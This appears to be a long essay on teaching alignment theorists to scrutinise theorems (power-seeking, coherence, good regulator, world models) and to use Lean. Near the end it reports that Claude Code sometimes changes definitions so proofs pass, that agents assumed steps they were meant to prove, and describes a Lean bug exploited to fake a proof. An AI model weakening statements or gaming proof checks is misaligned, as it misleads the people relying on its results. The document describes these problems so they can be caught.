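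A defender could count only the outcomes that differ in something the agent cares about, such as the number of boxes on a shelf. That seems reasonable to me, but someone then has to find out what trained systems care about. Much of the theorem's appeal was that it seemed to work without that knowledge.

Thorstad's criticism leaves open whether trained systems will be harmless. To support the view that capable models understand human values, he asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused. The refusal is some evidence that the model understands the moral problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a system would do if it controlled a laboratory.

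### Coherence theorems

The power-seeking theorems start with an agent that has goals. A common argument that advanced AI will have goals in the relevant sense relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It is about preferences between lotteries, which give various outcomes with known probabilities. It assumes four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
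- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent meets these conditions exactly when we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected (average) utility. We can find these numbers from the agent's choices. Suppose the warehouse robot's best outcome is twenty shelved boxes, which we give a utility of 1, and its worst is none, which we give a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between ten boxes for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of twenty and a 30% chance of none, ten boxes have a utility of 0.7. Independence then lets us replace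 every outcome in a lottery with an equally good gamble between twenty boxes and none. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble, whose chance of twenty boxes equals the lottery's expected utility.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem takes its four conditions as assumptions, so it gives no reason to expect that an AI will meet them. Formalizing the proof in Lean doesn't provide one either. The popular reading of the theorem is that an advanced AI must maximize expected utility, because otherwise it will lose things it values. The usual illustration is a money pump, which is not part of the theorem. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar for each of three swaps and end up with what it started with.

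The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a broader objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). People in AI safety often cite theorems to show that an agent that doesn't act as if it maximizes expected utility risks pursuing a dominated strategy, meaning one it prefers less than another available strategy. Thornley argues that none of the cited theorems shows this.

Much of the dispute is about completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a new laptop to a scratched one but can't rank either against a holiday. Making the laptop slightly better or worse doesn't settle the choice, so the agent isn't indifferent. It could then swap the new laptop for the holiday and the holiday for the scratched laptop, and end up worse off. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the scratched laptop without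 having to rank the holiday against either laptop.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* rejected the argument and thought the title was wrong. They wanted a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of showing that incoherent agents lose out. Another objected that Thornley defined "coherence theorem" too strictly. On a looser definition, the theorem only has to show that agents that avoid certain self-defeating choices are coherent in some particular way.

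Defenders also cite other results, such as the complete class theorem in statistics. It shows that, under certain conditions, if no other rule dominates a decision rule, then that rule minimizes average loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states of the world. This is much closer to the popular reading because it starts with avoiding dominated choices. But it also starts with a numerical loss for each outcome, so it assumes something like a utility function.

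Thornley seems right that these theorems don't support "must". Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the weaker conclusion that the possibility of losing out creates pressure towards consistent goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that advanced AI systems don't have to meet the conditions, but that those already at least slightly goal-directed face some pressure to become more coherent. A mentee who wants to use the weaker claim still needs to find out how strong this pressure is compared with everything else that shapes a system during training.

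The definition of an outcome also matters. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, any behaviour, even that of a robot that only twitches, maximizes some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to the history the agent brings about and 0 to all others. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) instead considers an agent that cares only about the state of the world at one final time. Coherence then rules out some behaviour. For example, if an agent can always finish at either X or Y, and it chooses X when it comes from the north and Y when it comes from the south, no utility function over final states makes both choices strictly best.

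In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes a real system he had found that didn't fit the popular reading. Financial markets are very hard to get free money out of, so he expected a market to have a utility function and went looking for it. He eventually came across a result in economics that even ideal markets, which nobody can exploit, need not have one.

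In his example, a market's traders hold 100 Apple and 100 Google shares between them and end up with 150 of each. The exchange rate they will then accept depends on the trades they made to get there, because different series of trades leave different people rich. He said the numbers were too messy to work out on the spot, but a market with two traders is manageable. Ann always keeps three quarters of her wealth in Apple and the rest in Google, and Bob does the opposite. If they are equally rich, half their combined wealth is in Apple, so with 150 shares of each, one Apple share is worth one Google share. If Ann traded better and now has five sixths of the wealth, two thirds of the total is in Apple, and one Apple share is worth two Google shares.

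The market holds the same shares in both cases but accepts different trades, so no single utility function over its holdings can describe it. Yet nobody can pump money out of it, because Ann and Bob both refuse trades that would leave them worse off.

Like Lakatos, Wentworth thinks researchers should respond to a mismatch like this by checking which of the theorem's assumptions failed. Here, the failed assumption was that preferences don't depend on past trades.

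### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper whose title became a popular slogan, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." People cite it as proof that a capable AI must contain a model of the world. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem can't show that machines are conscious, and challenges the premise that having a model is enough for consciousness. But it accepts without question that a good regulator has to contain a model, so it overlooks an earlier gap in the argument, between the slogan and the proof.

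A heater that responds to the weather illustrates what Conant and Ashby proved. The heater detects the weather exactly, then turns on or off, and the weather and the heater together determine the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby count the heater as good if the temperature has the lowest possible entropy, meaning it is as predictable as possible. For example, the entropy is 1 bit if two temperatures are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if one of them occurs 90% of the time.

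If the heater sometimes produces one temperature and sometimes another in the same weather, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best heater therefore produces only one temperature in each kind of weather, and the simplest heater that does this also takes only one action in each kind. Conant and Ashby call this rule from weather to actions a model.

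The rule may contain no information about the weather. In a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, the heater can stay on all the time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*, citing Wentworth, that the rule can assign the same action to every state and still count as a model. In the insulated room, a heater that is always off is just as good by this definition, since a room that is always freezing is perfectly predictable.

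*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) cites similar complaints that the definitions of "model" and "good" are loose and that the proof doesn't clearly establish the headline claim. One attempt at a better version, *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), proves that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the observer could choose another interpretation with a simpler model, and the model in the theorem need not match the real environment. A mentee would need evidence about the agent's internal workings to conclude that it contains a model.

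Wentworth proposed a stronger version in 2021. In his setting, the regulator receives evidence about the system, stores some information, and only later learns which task it must perform. He proved that if the regulator must do as well as possible on a rich enough range of tasks, and stores no more than it needs, then the stored information is equivalent to the probability of each state of the system given the evidence.

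Suppose a robot looks at the sky in the morning and leaves itself a note. If it only has to decide whether to take an umbrella, and takes one when the chance of rain is above 50%, the note can be "yes" or "no". A morning with a 10% chance of rain and one with a 40% chance both get "no". But if someone may later offer the robot any bet on rain, at any odds, it should accept some bets after one of these mornings that it should refuse after the other, so the note has to record the probability.

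This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. The bridge premises are also easier to investigate. A mentee can ask whether a system faces varied tasks, whether it has to remember evidence before it knows the task, and whether anything makes it discard what it doesn't need. The last premise is the least convincing for large neural networks, which may have plenty of room to store information they don't need.

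Dovetail considers the original theorem worth knowing but notes that people disagree about what it shows. One of the group's posts proves a version for a regulator that is meant to produce a predictable output but has incomplete or inaccurate information about its environment.

### The world-model theorem

The theorem by Richens and colleagues that Cifuentes extended at Dovetail also relies on a variety of goals. An outsider can reconstruct a competent agent's environment from its choices because each choice between two goals shows which one the agent is more likely to achieve.

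Suppose a robot can press a button that works 70% of the time. An outsider who doesn't know this rate offers the robot a choice between two goals: getting at most *k* successes in 100 presses, or getting more than *k*. The robot's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A competent robot switches from the second goal to the first when *k* reaches about 70, so the outsider can estimate the rate by trying different values of *k*.

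Let *P* be the true probability that an action leads to a particular state. Suppose that, for every goal with up to *n* steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues show that the error in the recovered value of *P* is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent with *n* = 101 and *P* = 0.7, the error is at most 0.065. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences of goals. But the guarantee is weak for rare events. If *P* is one in a thousand, the bound is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard of competence without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

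*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) gives the popular reading, that any agent able to generalize across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. This is fairly close to the theorem, which has some demanding assumptions. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, and that the agent sees the whole state and doesn't randomize. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a world in which someone can switch the agent off permanently, or the fork in the power-seeking example.

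Richens and colleagues also proved that agents concerned only with the next step are an exception. Watching a perfect agent of this kind may reveal nothing about the probabilities. They add that a model an outsider can recover from behaviour isn't necessarily one the agent uses for planning. The recovered model also may not show which of two correlated variables causes the other.

An experiment tested what happens when one of the theorem's assumptions fails. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every trained agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. A simplified version of the paper's method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, although a 20-state environment is much simpler than the open-ended tasks that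 language models perform.

Cifuentes's extension to agents that randomize or see only part of the world made two bridge premises unnecessary, which is better than finding evidence for them. A mentee who has found a theorem with an unrealistic assumption can likewise try to extend it to cases where the assumption fails.

### A one-page exercise

Familiar words make bridge premises easy to miss. In *Dreams of AI alignment*, Turner lists "power-seeking", "optimal" and "reward" among terms whose everyday meanings can mislead researchers, and estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such confusions. He tells his mentees which substitute terms help him think and lets them decide whether to use them. One reader replied that it is better to criticize faulty arguments than vocabulary. Another suggested asking for a typical example whenever someone uses a word like "optimizer".

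The mentor chooses a theorem, preferably one the mentee already likes to cite, and asks for the following on a single page:

1. Copy out the theorem with its definitions and assumptions. Replace suggestive words with plain descriptions, such as "average best reward" for "power".
2. Beside it, write the conclusion as a sentence about a specific kind of AI system, such as a language model that runs a company's warehouse.
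3. Circle every word that appears on both sides, and check that it means the same thing in each place.
4. List the bridge premises. For each one, write down the best evidence for it, or "none".
5. Describe a system that satisfies the theorem but not the conclusion, and mark the premise that fails.
6. Rewrite the conclusion so that it relies only on premises with some evidence, and put the others after the word "if".

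For the power-seeking theorems, the system in step 5 might be an agent that has learned to rank "off" above everything else. The rewritten conclusion could be that a system whose goal can redirect its choices will usually prefer the branch with more outcomes, if training spreads goals roughly evenly over those outcomes. This is much less dramatic than "AI will seek power", and the mentee may be reluctant to put it in a paper's introduction. The mentor can point out that finding out whether the condition after "if" holds is a possible next project, though it probably needs experiments on trained systems.

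## Proof assistants as a check on a trainee's work

Listing bridge premises is worthwhile only if the theorem on the left side of the page is true. The resampling theorem was false, and confirming that by hand took days. A proof assistant can do much of this checking automatically. Many mathematicians now use one called Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft Research in 2013.

### How Lean checks a proof

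Every object in Lean, such as the payoff or the human's policy in the off-switch game, has a type. Lean also treats every statement as a type, whose objects are the proofs of that statement. To prove a statement, a person constructs an object, and Lean checks that it has that statement as its type.

In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) define a number *n* as odd if *n* = 2*k* + 1 for some *k*. A proof that 3 is odd then consists of the number 1 and a proof that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1. If a trainee offers 2 instead of 1, Lean rejects the proof because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q.

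People usually build these objects with commands called tactics. After each command, Lean displays what they have assumed and what they still have to prove. A tactic can use search or guesswork, or contain mistakes, without putting the result at risk, because the kernel, a small program of about 8,000 lines, checks the finished object. Other programmers have written independent checkers, so a cautious user can check the same proof with a second program.

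Most users also rely on Mathlib, a shared library that in March 2026 contained 266,437 theorems and 127,144 definitions from 772 contributors. A trainee can use any of these theorems without understanding its proof, and Lean checks that its conditions hold. But Mathlib has gaps. One project needed more than 43,000 lines of Lean to formalize de Finetti's theorem, a result about random sequences, and most of the effort went into background material that Mathlib lacked.

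In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean gives a warning and then treats the statement as proved. A trainee who is stuck on a step can write `sorry` in place of its proof and check whether the rest of the argument follows from that step.

Another command, `#print axioms`, lists the basic assumptions behind a theorem. An ordinary proof uses at most three standard ones, such as the assumption that one can pick an element from anything non-empty. If the proof relies on a `sorry`, even indirectly through other lemmas, the list includes it. Wentworth and Lorell had to work out by hand which of their results depended on the resampling theorem. With the theory in Lean, they could have replaced the faulty proof with `sorry` and used this command to find every theorem that depended on it.

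### A short proof, with and without its hypothesis

Let P be "the supervisor presses the switch" and Q be "the robot turns off". If P is true and P implies Q, then Q is true. In Lean, the proof looks like this:

```
example (P Q : Prop) (hP : P) (hPQ : P → Q) : Q := by
  apply hPQ
  exact hP
```

The first line introduces two statements, P and Q (`Prop` is the type of statements). It then assumes a proof of P, named `hP`, and a proof that P implies Q, named `hPQ`. The Q after the last single colon is the goal.

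Since `hPQ` turns a proof of P into a proof of Q, it is enough to prove P. The command `apply hPQ` therefore changes the goal from Q to P. The command `exact hP` supplies the proof of P, and Lean reports that no goals remain.

Suppose the trainee takes it for granted that the switch works, leaves out `hPQ`, and tries to finish with `exact hP`. Lean marks the line and reports a "type mismatch", showing that `hP` has type P where type Q was expected. If the trainee tries `apply hPQ` instead, Lean reports that the name is unknown.

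Neither message identifies the missing assumption. But Lean also displays the trainee's only assumption, P, and the goal, Q, so the trainee can see that nothing connects them. The trainee then has to decide what to add, perhaps that pressing the switch always cuts the power, or that the robot hasn't disabled the switch.

The same message can also result from a simple slip. *Teaching "Foundations of Mathematics" with the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bottoni, Cattaneo and Saçıkara, 2025) reproduces it for a student who had both assumptions and used the wrong one. Lean also rejects proofs over differences that no mathematician would care about. If a trainee has shown that *x* = 3 and the goal is 3 = *x*, they have to swap the sides before Lean will accept it. Beginners need some help at first to tell errors in their idea from errors in notation.

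### What a busy mentor cannot supply

Altair could not keep up with the technical detail of four fellows' projects. Few mentors have time to check every line of a draft, and almost none can do it while the trainee is still typing. *Using the Proof Assistant Lean in Undergraduate Mathematics Classrooms* (Hanna, Larvor and Yan) recommends Lean for teaching partly because it checks each step instantly, though it acknowledges that students must learn Lean's syntax. *Hazel Prover* (Keenan, Kheterpal and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that proof graders are often inconsistent and that students rarely look at comments that arrive late. It also quotes Jeremy Avigad, who found that "at least with Lean" his students knew what the rules were.

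Whether Lean accepts a proof also doesn't depend on the author's reputation or anyone's confidence in the result. When Gillen and Harwood's code produced a counterexample to the resampling proof, they trusted the proof enough to suspect their code. Anyone trying to write that proof in Lean would have got stuck at the faulty approximation.

A trainee might misread why Lean rejected a step. The step may be false, it may be true but need another lemma, or the trainee may have typed it wrongly, and the rejection doesn't show which. The trainee still has to look for a case in which the step fails, as they would with a proof on paper.

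### Evidence from university courses

Most evidence on learning with proof assistants comes from undergraduates. In *Learning about Proof with the Theorem Prover LEAN*, Thoma and Iannone (2021) studied first-year students at a highly selective British university, where a professor ran voluntary evening workshops on Lean. They analysed 36 students' attempts at an unfamiliar problem, seven by regular Lean users and 29 by others.

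The problem concerned perfect numbers, whose divisors add up to exactly twice the number. For example, the divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12. Students had to decide whether multiplying a perfect number by a positive whole number *k* always gives an abundant number, whose divisors add up to more than twice the number. This is false when *k* is 1 but true for every larger *k*, because multiplying the original divisors by *k* gives divisors of the new number that add up to twice its value, and 1 is a further divisor.

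Six of the seven Lean users produced a valid proof, some with minor errors, compared with seven of the 29 others. When Thoma and Iannone compared proofs that had received the same score, they found that the Lean users tended to define their symbols more carefully, write in full sentences and divide the proof into explicit subgoals, which Lean requires.

The seven had chosen to attend extra mathematics sessions, so Lean may not be the reason they did better. In the wider class, Lean users had not scored significantly higher on a test near the start of the course. That makes it less likely that the seven were simply stronger students, but they may have been more motivated. The one Lean user who failed became preoccupied with notation and never tried an example, which is a warning for mentors.

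*Interactive theorem provers for university mathematics* (Iannone and Thoma, 2023) reports what students in the same year group thought of Lean, based on 99 questionnaires and 37 interviews. Only 18 of the 300 students on the course attended the workshops regularly. Of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 said they lacked time and 23 found the language too difficult. Many complained about the syntax, and one compared using Lean to "talking math in French". At least eight saw no connection between writing Lean code and writing a proof on paper.

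One regular user of Lean had proved a result about greatest common divisors on paper for positive integers, then discovered while writing it in Lean that it held for all integers. Another had started checking special cases, such as the fact that 2 is the only even prime, but said he sometimes lost sight of the whole proof because he just proved whatever Lean displayed next. The first student found that trying to be rigorous from the start slowed him down, and that it was better to find a likely solution by intuition first. This agrees with Shimi's and Garrabrant's advice against formalizing too soon.

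Bottoni and colleagues ran a smaller study at the University of Zurich, in which five volunteers attended eleven Lean sessions during a first-year course. The volunteers had done about as well as everyone else on the first exercise sheet, but they averaged 46 points out of 60 on the final exam, compared with 34.9 for 52 other students, a statistically significant difference. In interviews that tested their proof writing, the five averaged 28.8 out of 48 and four other students averaged 24, but this difference was not statistically significant.

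One of the five students already had a degree in informatics and had formalized mathematics in Lean. Without her, the Lean group's interview average falls to about 26, so roughly half of the group's small advantage came from her. She was also the only student to solve a logic problem in the intended way, although Bottoni and colleagues had chosen the problem to favour the Lean group.

The best evidence about whether practice with a proof assistant transfers to written proof comes from another tool, Hazel Prover, which Keenan and colleagues built for proofs about short computer programs, such as a proof that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. In the first version, students double-clicked on an expression and the software worked out the next step. Nearly half of the 21 undergraduates who answered a survey said they could finish exercises by clicking randomly. On the written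 exam, the class did worse than earlier classes on almost every part of the induction question, and an unusually large share left the hardest part blank.

In the second version, students had to type each step, and the software only checked it. The share who could succeed by random clicking fell from 48% to 15%, and exam results returned to about their usual level. Students using the first version had often deleted correct steps, apparently because they weren't confident in them, but nobody using the second did.

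The two classes were small, and the second consisted of graduate students, so the redesign may not explain all of the improvement. But the result makes sense, because students who let the software do a step don't practise that step. A mentor who wants a trainee to learn from Lean should ask the trainee to work out the important steps before using automation. During their sessions, Bottoni and colleagues switched off an AI assistant that suggested code because it made some exercises too easy, and AI systems can now write entire formal proofs.

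*Proof Assistants for Teaching* (Tran Minh, Gonnord and Narboux, 2025), a survey of the field, found relatively few studies of how proof assistants affect written proofs and no systematic comparison of different assistants. It describes a course that used three intermediate levels of formality to get from a computer proof to a textbook one. A mentor can do something similar by asking the trainee to explain a finished Lean proof on paper without mentioning any tactics. This is worth doing with researchers too, because they will eventually have to persuade readers who don't use Lean.

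### What formalizing a proof taught Peter Scholze

The best-known case of an expert asking for this kind of check is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, had worked with Dustin Clausen on a theorem needed for a new approach to analysis. Scholze was obsessed with the proof for much of 2019 and still had "some small lingering doubts" about it, so in 2020 he challenged people to formalize it.

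Johan Commelin led a team that verified Peter Scholze's proof in Lean. De Moura (2026) reports in his slides, *Lean*, that the team needed to make only minor corrections, and that it verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and was presenting a success, but Scholze was also enthusiastic, describing Lean as an assistant for finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the proof.

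Partway through the project, Scholze wrote that the work had also made him realize that the main step of his proof turns a badly behaved problem about real numbers into a better behaved one about whole numbers. A referee who only confirmed that the proof was correct would not have told him this.

Formalization also makes a result easier to change. Freer and Subramanian mention the mathematician Terence Tao's example of someone improving a constant in a theorem from 12 to 11. They change the number in the Lean file, and Lean shows which later steps no longer work. On paper, somebody would have to reread everything that used the old constant. This kind of checking is useful for a result like the theorem about deterministic latents, because contributors soon improved its constant.

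A trainee in alignment theory usually lacks the finished proof and team of volunteers that Scholze had. The trainee may rewrite their definitions every week, and then much of their Lean code has to change too.

### Formalizations in alignment theory

Altair tried to pay contractors to write Lean proofs of the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem. Many people were interested, but he soon decided the work would probably cost far too much for what it would deliver. He still wanted it done, and invited anyone who could do it at a reasonable price to persuade him that they could.

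A Lean proof would have been more useful for the internal model principle than for the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby's critics mainly object to what the good regulator theorem means by "model" and "good", so a Lean proof would only have confirmed reasoning that few people questioned. People often quote the internal model principle in a sentence that leaves out most of its conditions, and a Lean version would have to include them all.

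Even so, a trainee could get much of this benefit by formalizing only the definitions and the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Lean would still check that every object has a type and that each function receives inputs of the right type. This might take days instead of months if Mathlib has the necessary background. The mentor would also have an exact statement to discuss.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues formalized in Lean a theorem about debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a person with limited time judges between them. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one has far more. The Lean proof covers a protocol in which the judge's answers are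 partly random. It shows that the protocol usually reaches the right verdict, and that the number of questions the judge must answer does not grow with the length of the disputed reasoning.

A machine check is valuable here because the debaters only estimate how the judge would answer. The proof therefore has to show that many small errors don't add up to a wrong verdict, and it is easy to make a mistake in this step by hand. The theorem also requires stability, meaning that a small change in the probabilities of the judge's answers has only a limited effect on the final result. A long argument that fails if the judge makes one mistake may not be stable enough. The claim that the questions people care about meet this condition is a bridge premise, which Lean can't check.

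The latest addition is Lorell's Lean proof about natural latents, which settled the conjecture without giving people an explanation they could read.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof proves the statement as written, but not that the statement is the one its author intended. Freer and Subramanian list several ways the two statements can differ, including a subtly incorrect definition and a forgotten condition.

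They also warn about functions that return a default value, usually 0, where mathematicians would call the result undefined, as in division by zero. Shimi's measure of how badly a goal explains a system's behaviour divides by the value of the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 0 and the system chooses one worth −5. On paper, the trainee would have to divide 5 by 0 and would notice the problem. In Lean, 5 divided by 0 is 0, which would mean that the goal explains this choice perfectly. A trainee could prove theorems about the measure without seeing an error message.

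If a theorem is false because it lacks a condition, the trainee cannot finish the proof. But if a theorem's conditions are too strong, the proof only becomes easier. In the extreme case, nothing interesting satisfies the conditions, and the theorem is true but almost empty.

In *From Axioms to Algorithms*, Li (2025) formalized the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem about expected utility and its proof in Lean. Li argues that formalization removes hidden assumptions and clarifies what happens in boundary cases. The Lean version makes some details explicit. For example, anyone who combines two lotteries has to show that the weight is between 0 and 1, and Li states the independence condition separately for preference and for indifference.

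The problem is the continuity condition. Li's version, in both words and code, applies whenever A is at least as good as B, B is at least as good as C, and A is strictly better than C. It requires one gamble between A and C to be strictly better than B and another to be strictly worse.

But "at least as good" allows B to be the same as A. Suppose the warehouse robot prefers twenty shelved boxes to none. Let A and B both be twenty boxes for certain, and let C be no boxes. The continuity condition then requires some gamble between twenty boxes and none to be strictly better than twenty boxes for certain. The independence condition implies that every such gamble is worse, because it adds a chance of ending up with no boxes.

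Only an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries can satisfy both printed conditions. The theorem is still true of that agent, because a constant utility function represents its preferences. But this is a tiny part of what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved, and it is no use for reasoning about an AI with goals.

The fix is to require A to be strictly better than B and B strictly better than C. Lean would then show whether any later step relied on the stronger condition.

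Freer and Subramanian recommend asking someone other than the author to read the formal statement before anyone spends time on a proof. They also suggest proving small lemmas to test the definitions. For this theorem, a trainee could start with an agent that faces only two outcomes, twenty boxes or none, and always prefers the lottery with the better chance of twenty. This agent obviously maximizes expected utility, so it should meet all the conditions. The trainee would get stuck trying to prove that it meets the printed continuity condition, because the proof would need a gamble with a more than 100% chance of twenty boxes.

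## AI systems that write and attack proofs

A trainee who gets stuck on that lemma learns that the continuity condition is wrong. But AI systems can now write many Lean proofs, so the trainee could give an AI the whole theorem, get back a proof that Lean accepts, and never try the lemma.

### How cheap proofs have become

In August 2026, dozens of AI agents running Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. In October, the company Axiom Math finished formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that this took 24 days and exposed 34 noteworthy problems and many small errors in the published record.

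Few mentees have that much computing power, but they may not need it. Anthropic also describes a small experiment in which agents on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. A single attempt on a modest budget is much less reliable. The best model tested in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) produced valid Lean proofs for only 17% of 41 theorems from recent papers. In alignment theory, AI helped cut the factor in the natural latents theorem from 96 to below 7 in work on *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*.

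FormalSLT is a Lean library for statistical learning theory, which studies how well a system that fits its training data will do on new data. Over about 62 hours in May 2026, AI agents opened 67 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The project closed or replaced seven and merged the other 60, about one an hour, which is faster than a mentor could read them. *From Agents to Axioms* explains that every change had to compile in Lean, pass "proof-hygiene" checks and get through an audit of its axioms. None of these checks tests whether a theorem matches what its author meant.

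In *EconCSLib*, Garg (2026) used AI agents to formalize whole papers in economics and computation, seven of them Garg's own. By June the agents had finished 11 papers and parts of three more, and Garg had written no Lean. Each paper used nearly a week's allowance on a $200-a-month subscription.

The agents found no fatal mistakes but did find missing assumptions. One paper had a theorem that a change to a rating system makes a product's ratings vary less. The Lean proof needed the extra assumption that buyers are neither certain to like the product nor certain to dislike it, because otherwise the ratings don't vary in the first place.

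A mentee working by hand would have found this assumption by getting stuck. Garg's agents instead add any assumption the proof requires and record it in a report, which someone has to read. They also sometimes assumed an intermediate step they were supposed to prove.

### Checking that the statement is the right one

*AIProver* (2026) explains that a judge has to decide whether the formal theorem has statement fidelity, meaning that it uses the same definitions as the original, with no added assumptions or dropped conditions.

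Garg uses AI for most of the judging. One model translates the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics without seeing the paper, and a second compares the translation with the original. Across all 14 papers, the AI judge rated 290 of 293 statements as matching. People had reviewed only ten. Garg warns that the judge may make the same mistake as the agent that wrote the Lean.

Human review is difficult too. One of the papers uses Thompson sampling, a method that draws a random guess from the current beliefs and picks the option that looks best under that guess. The Lean definition is only a few lines long, but Garg admits to finding it hard to tell whether it is right. A statement can also look correct while relying on a faulty definition elsewhere in the library.

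*Lean Atlas* (2026) presents a tool that reduces the amount of reading. Given a theorem, it discards everything that only the proofs use and keeps the definitions that could change what the theorem means. For the off-switch theorem, a mentor would read the definitions of the payoff, the robot's belief and deferring, but could skip the lemma that averaging preserves inequalities.

Under a 2026 proposal on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects, a person would write the statements from the start. The applicant, a mathematician who completed MATS, wants to formalize mathematical work in AI safety, possibly including Wentworth's research and MIRI's work on logical induction. For each piece, the applicant would write a short article containing only definitions and claims in ordinary mathematical language. They would then write a Lean "target file" that follows the article, with `sorry` in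 place of every nontrivial proof.

AI systems would write most of the proofs in a separate file. A program called Comparator would check that the file matches the target.

The applicant has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change definitions to make a theorem easier to prove. Suppose a mentee asks an agent to prove that a robot never blocks its off switch. The agent could define "blocks" as cutting the cable, which leaves out distracting the supervisor. Lean would accept a proof using this definition, but Comparator would reject it because the definition no longer matches the target.

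Comparator can't help if the mentee wrote the narrow definition in the first place, so the target files would also contain sanity-check lemmas, small facts that test the definitions. One lemma could be that a robot has blocked the switch if it distracts the supervisor so that she can't reach it. The proof would fail under the narrow definition, and the mentee would have to widen it.

The applicant acknowledges that a lack of good definitions and conjectures holds back theoretical AI safety more than a lack of proofs does. For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. Faster proofs would not have helped Shimi justify his formula for goal-directedness.

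Some of the infrastructure already exists. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, which collects Lean proofs of relevant results and verdicts on submitted solutions to a list of open problems.

### A theorem with impossible assumptions

A warehouse robot has three possible actions, and the risk of each is the number of accidents it causes per thousand shifts. A mentee wants to assume that whenever an action is risky, a safer one is available. They write this target:

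```
theorem all_safe (risk : Fin 3 → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ a, ∃ b, risk b < risk a) :
    ∀ a, risk a = 0 := by
  sorry
```

`Fin 3` is a type with three objects, here the actions, and `ℕ` is the type of whole numbers from 0 upwards. The symbols `∀` and `∃` mean "for every" and "there is". The assumption `h` is that for every action there is another with a lower risk. The conclusion is that all three actions have zero risk.

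An AI system can easily replace the `sorry` with a valid proof. The proof starts with the action that has the lowest risk and uses `h` to find another action with a lower risk, which is a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof can conclude that every action is safe, but the same argument would also prove that every action is unsafe.

The mentee forgot to write "whenever an action is risky". The assumption should have been `∀ a, risk a > 0 → ∃ b, risk b < risk a`. Risks of 0, 2 and 5 satisfy this version but not the conclusion, because two of the actions cause accidents. The corrected assumption does imply that at least one action has zero risk, because if the lowest risk were above 0, there would have to be a lower one.

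Lean's list of axioms does not reveal the mistake, because the list covers only axioms and `h` is an assumption of the theorem. Comparator does not catch it either, because the mistake is in the target. But the mentee would notice it when trying to write down three numbers that satisfy `h`. A sanity-check lemma can make this step mandatory by requiring one example that meets all the assumptions at once. The example should also be one the mentee cares about, unlike the indifferent agent that met the printed von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

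Reading the list of axioms can still expose a different trick. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny file that Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept as a proof of the theorem. The file used a bug in an operation that extracts part of a text. When given an extremely large position, Lean's logical definition of the operation gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. The file used the two results to derive a contradiction, and from that the theorem. To do this it had to use a command that trusts compiled code, so its list of axioms included a fourth beyond the usual three. The Lean team has since fixed the bug.

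AI agents need to check statements as well. In the Fermat project, people wrote only the one-line goal, and the agents wrote all the intermediate statements. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before any attempt to prove it. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma. A second agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

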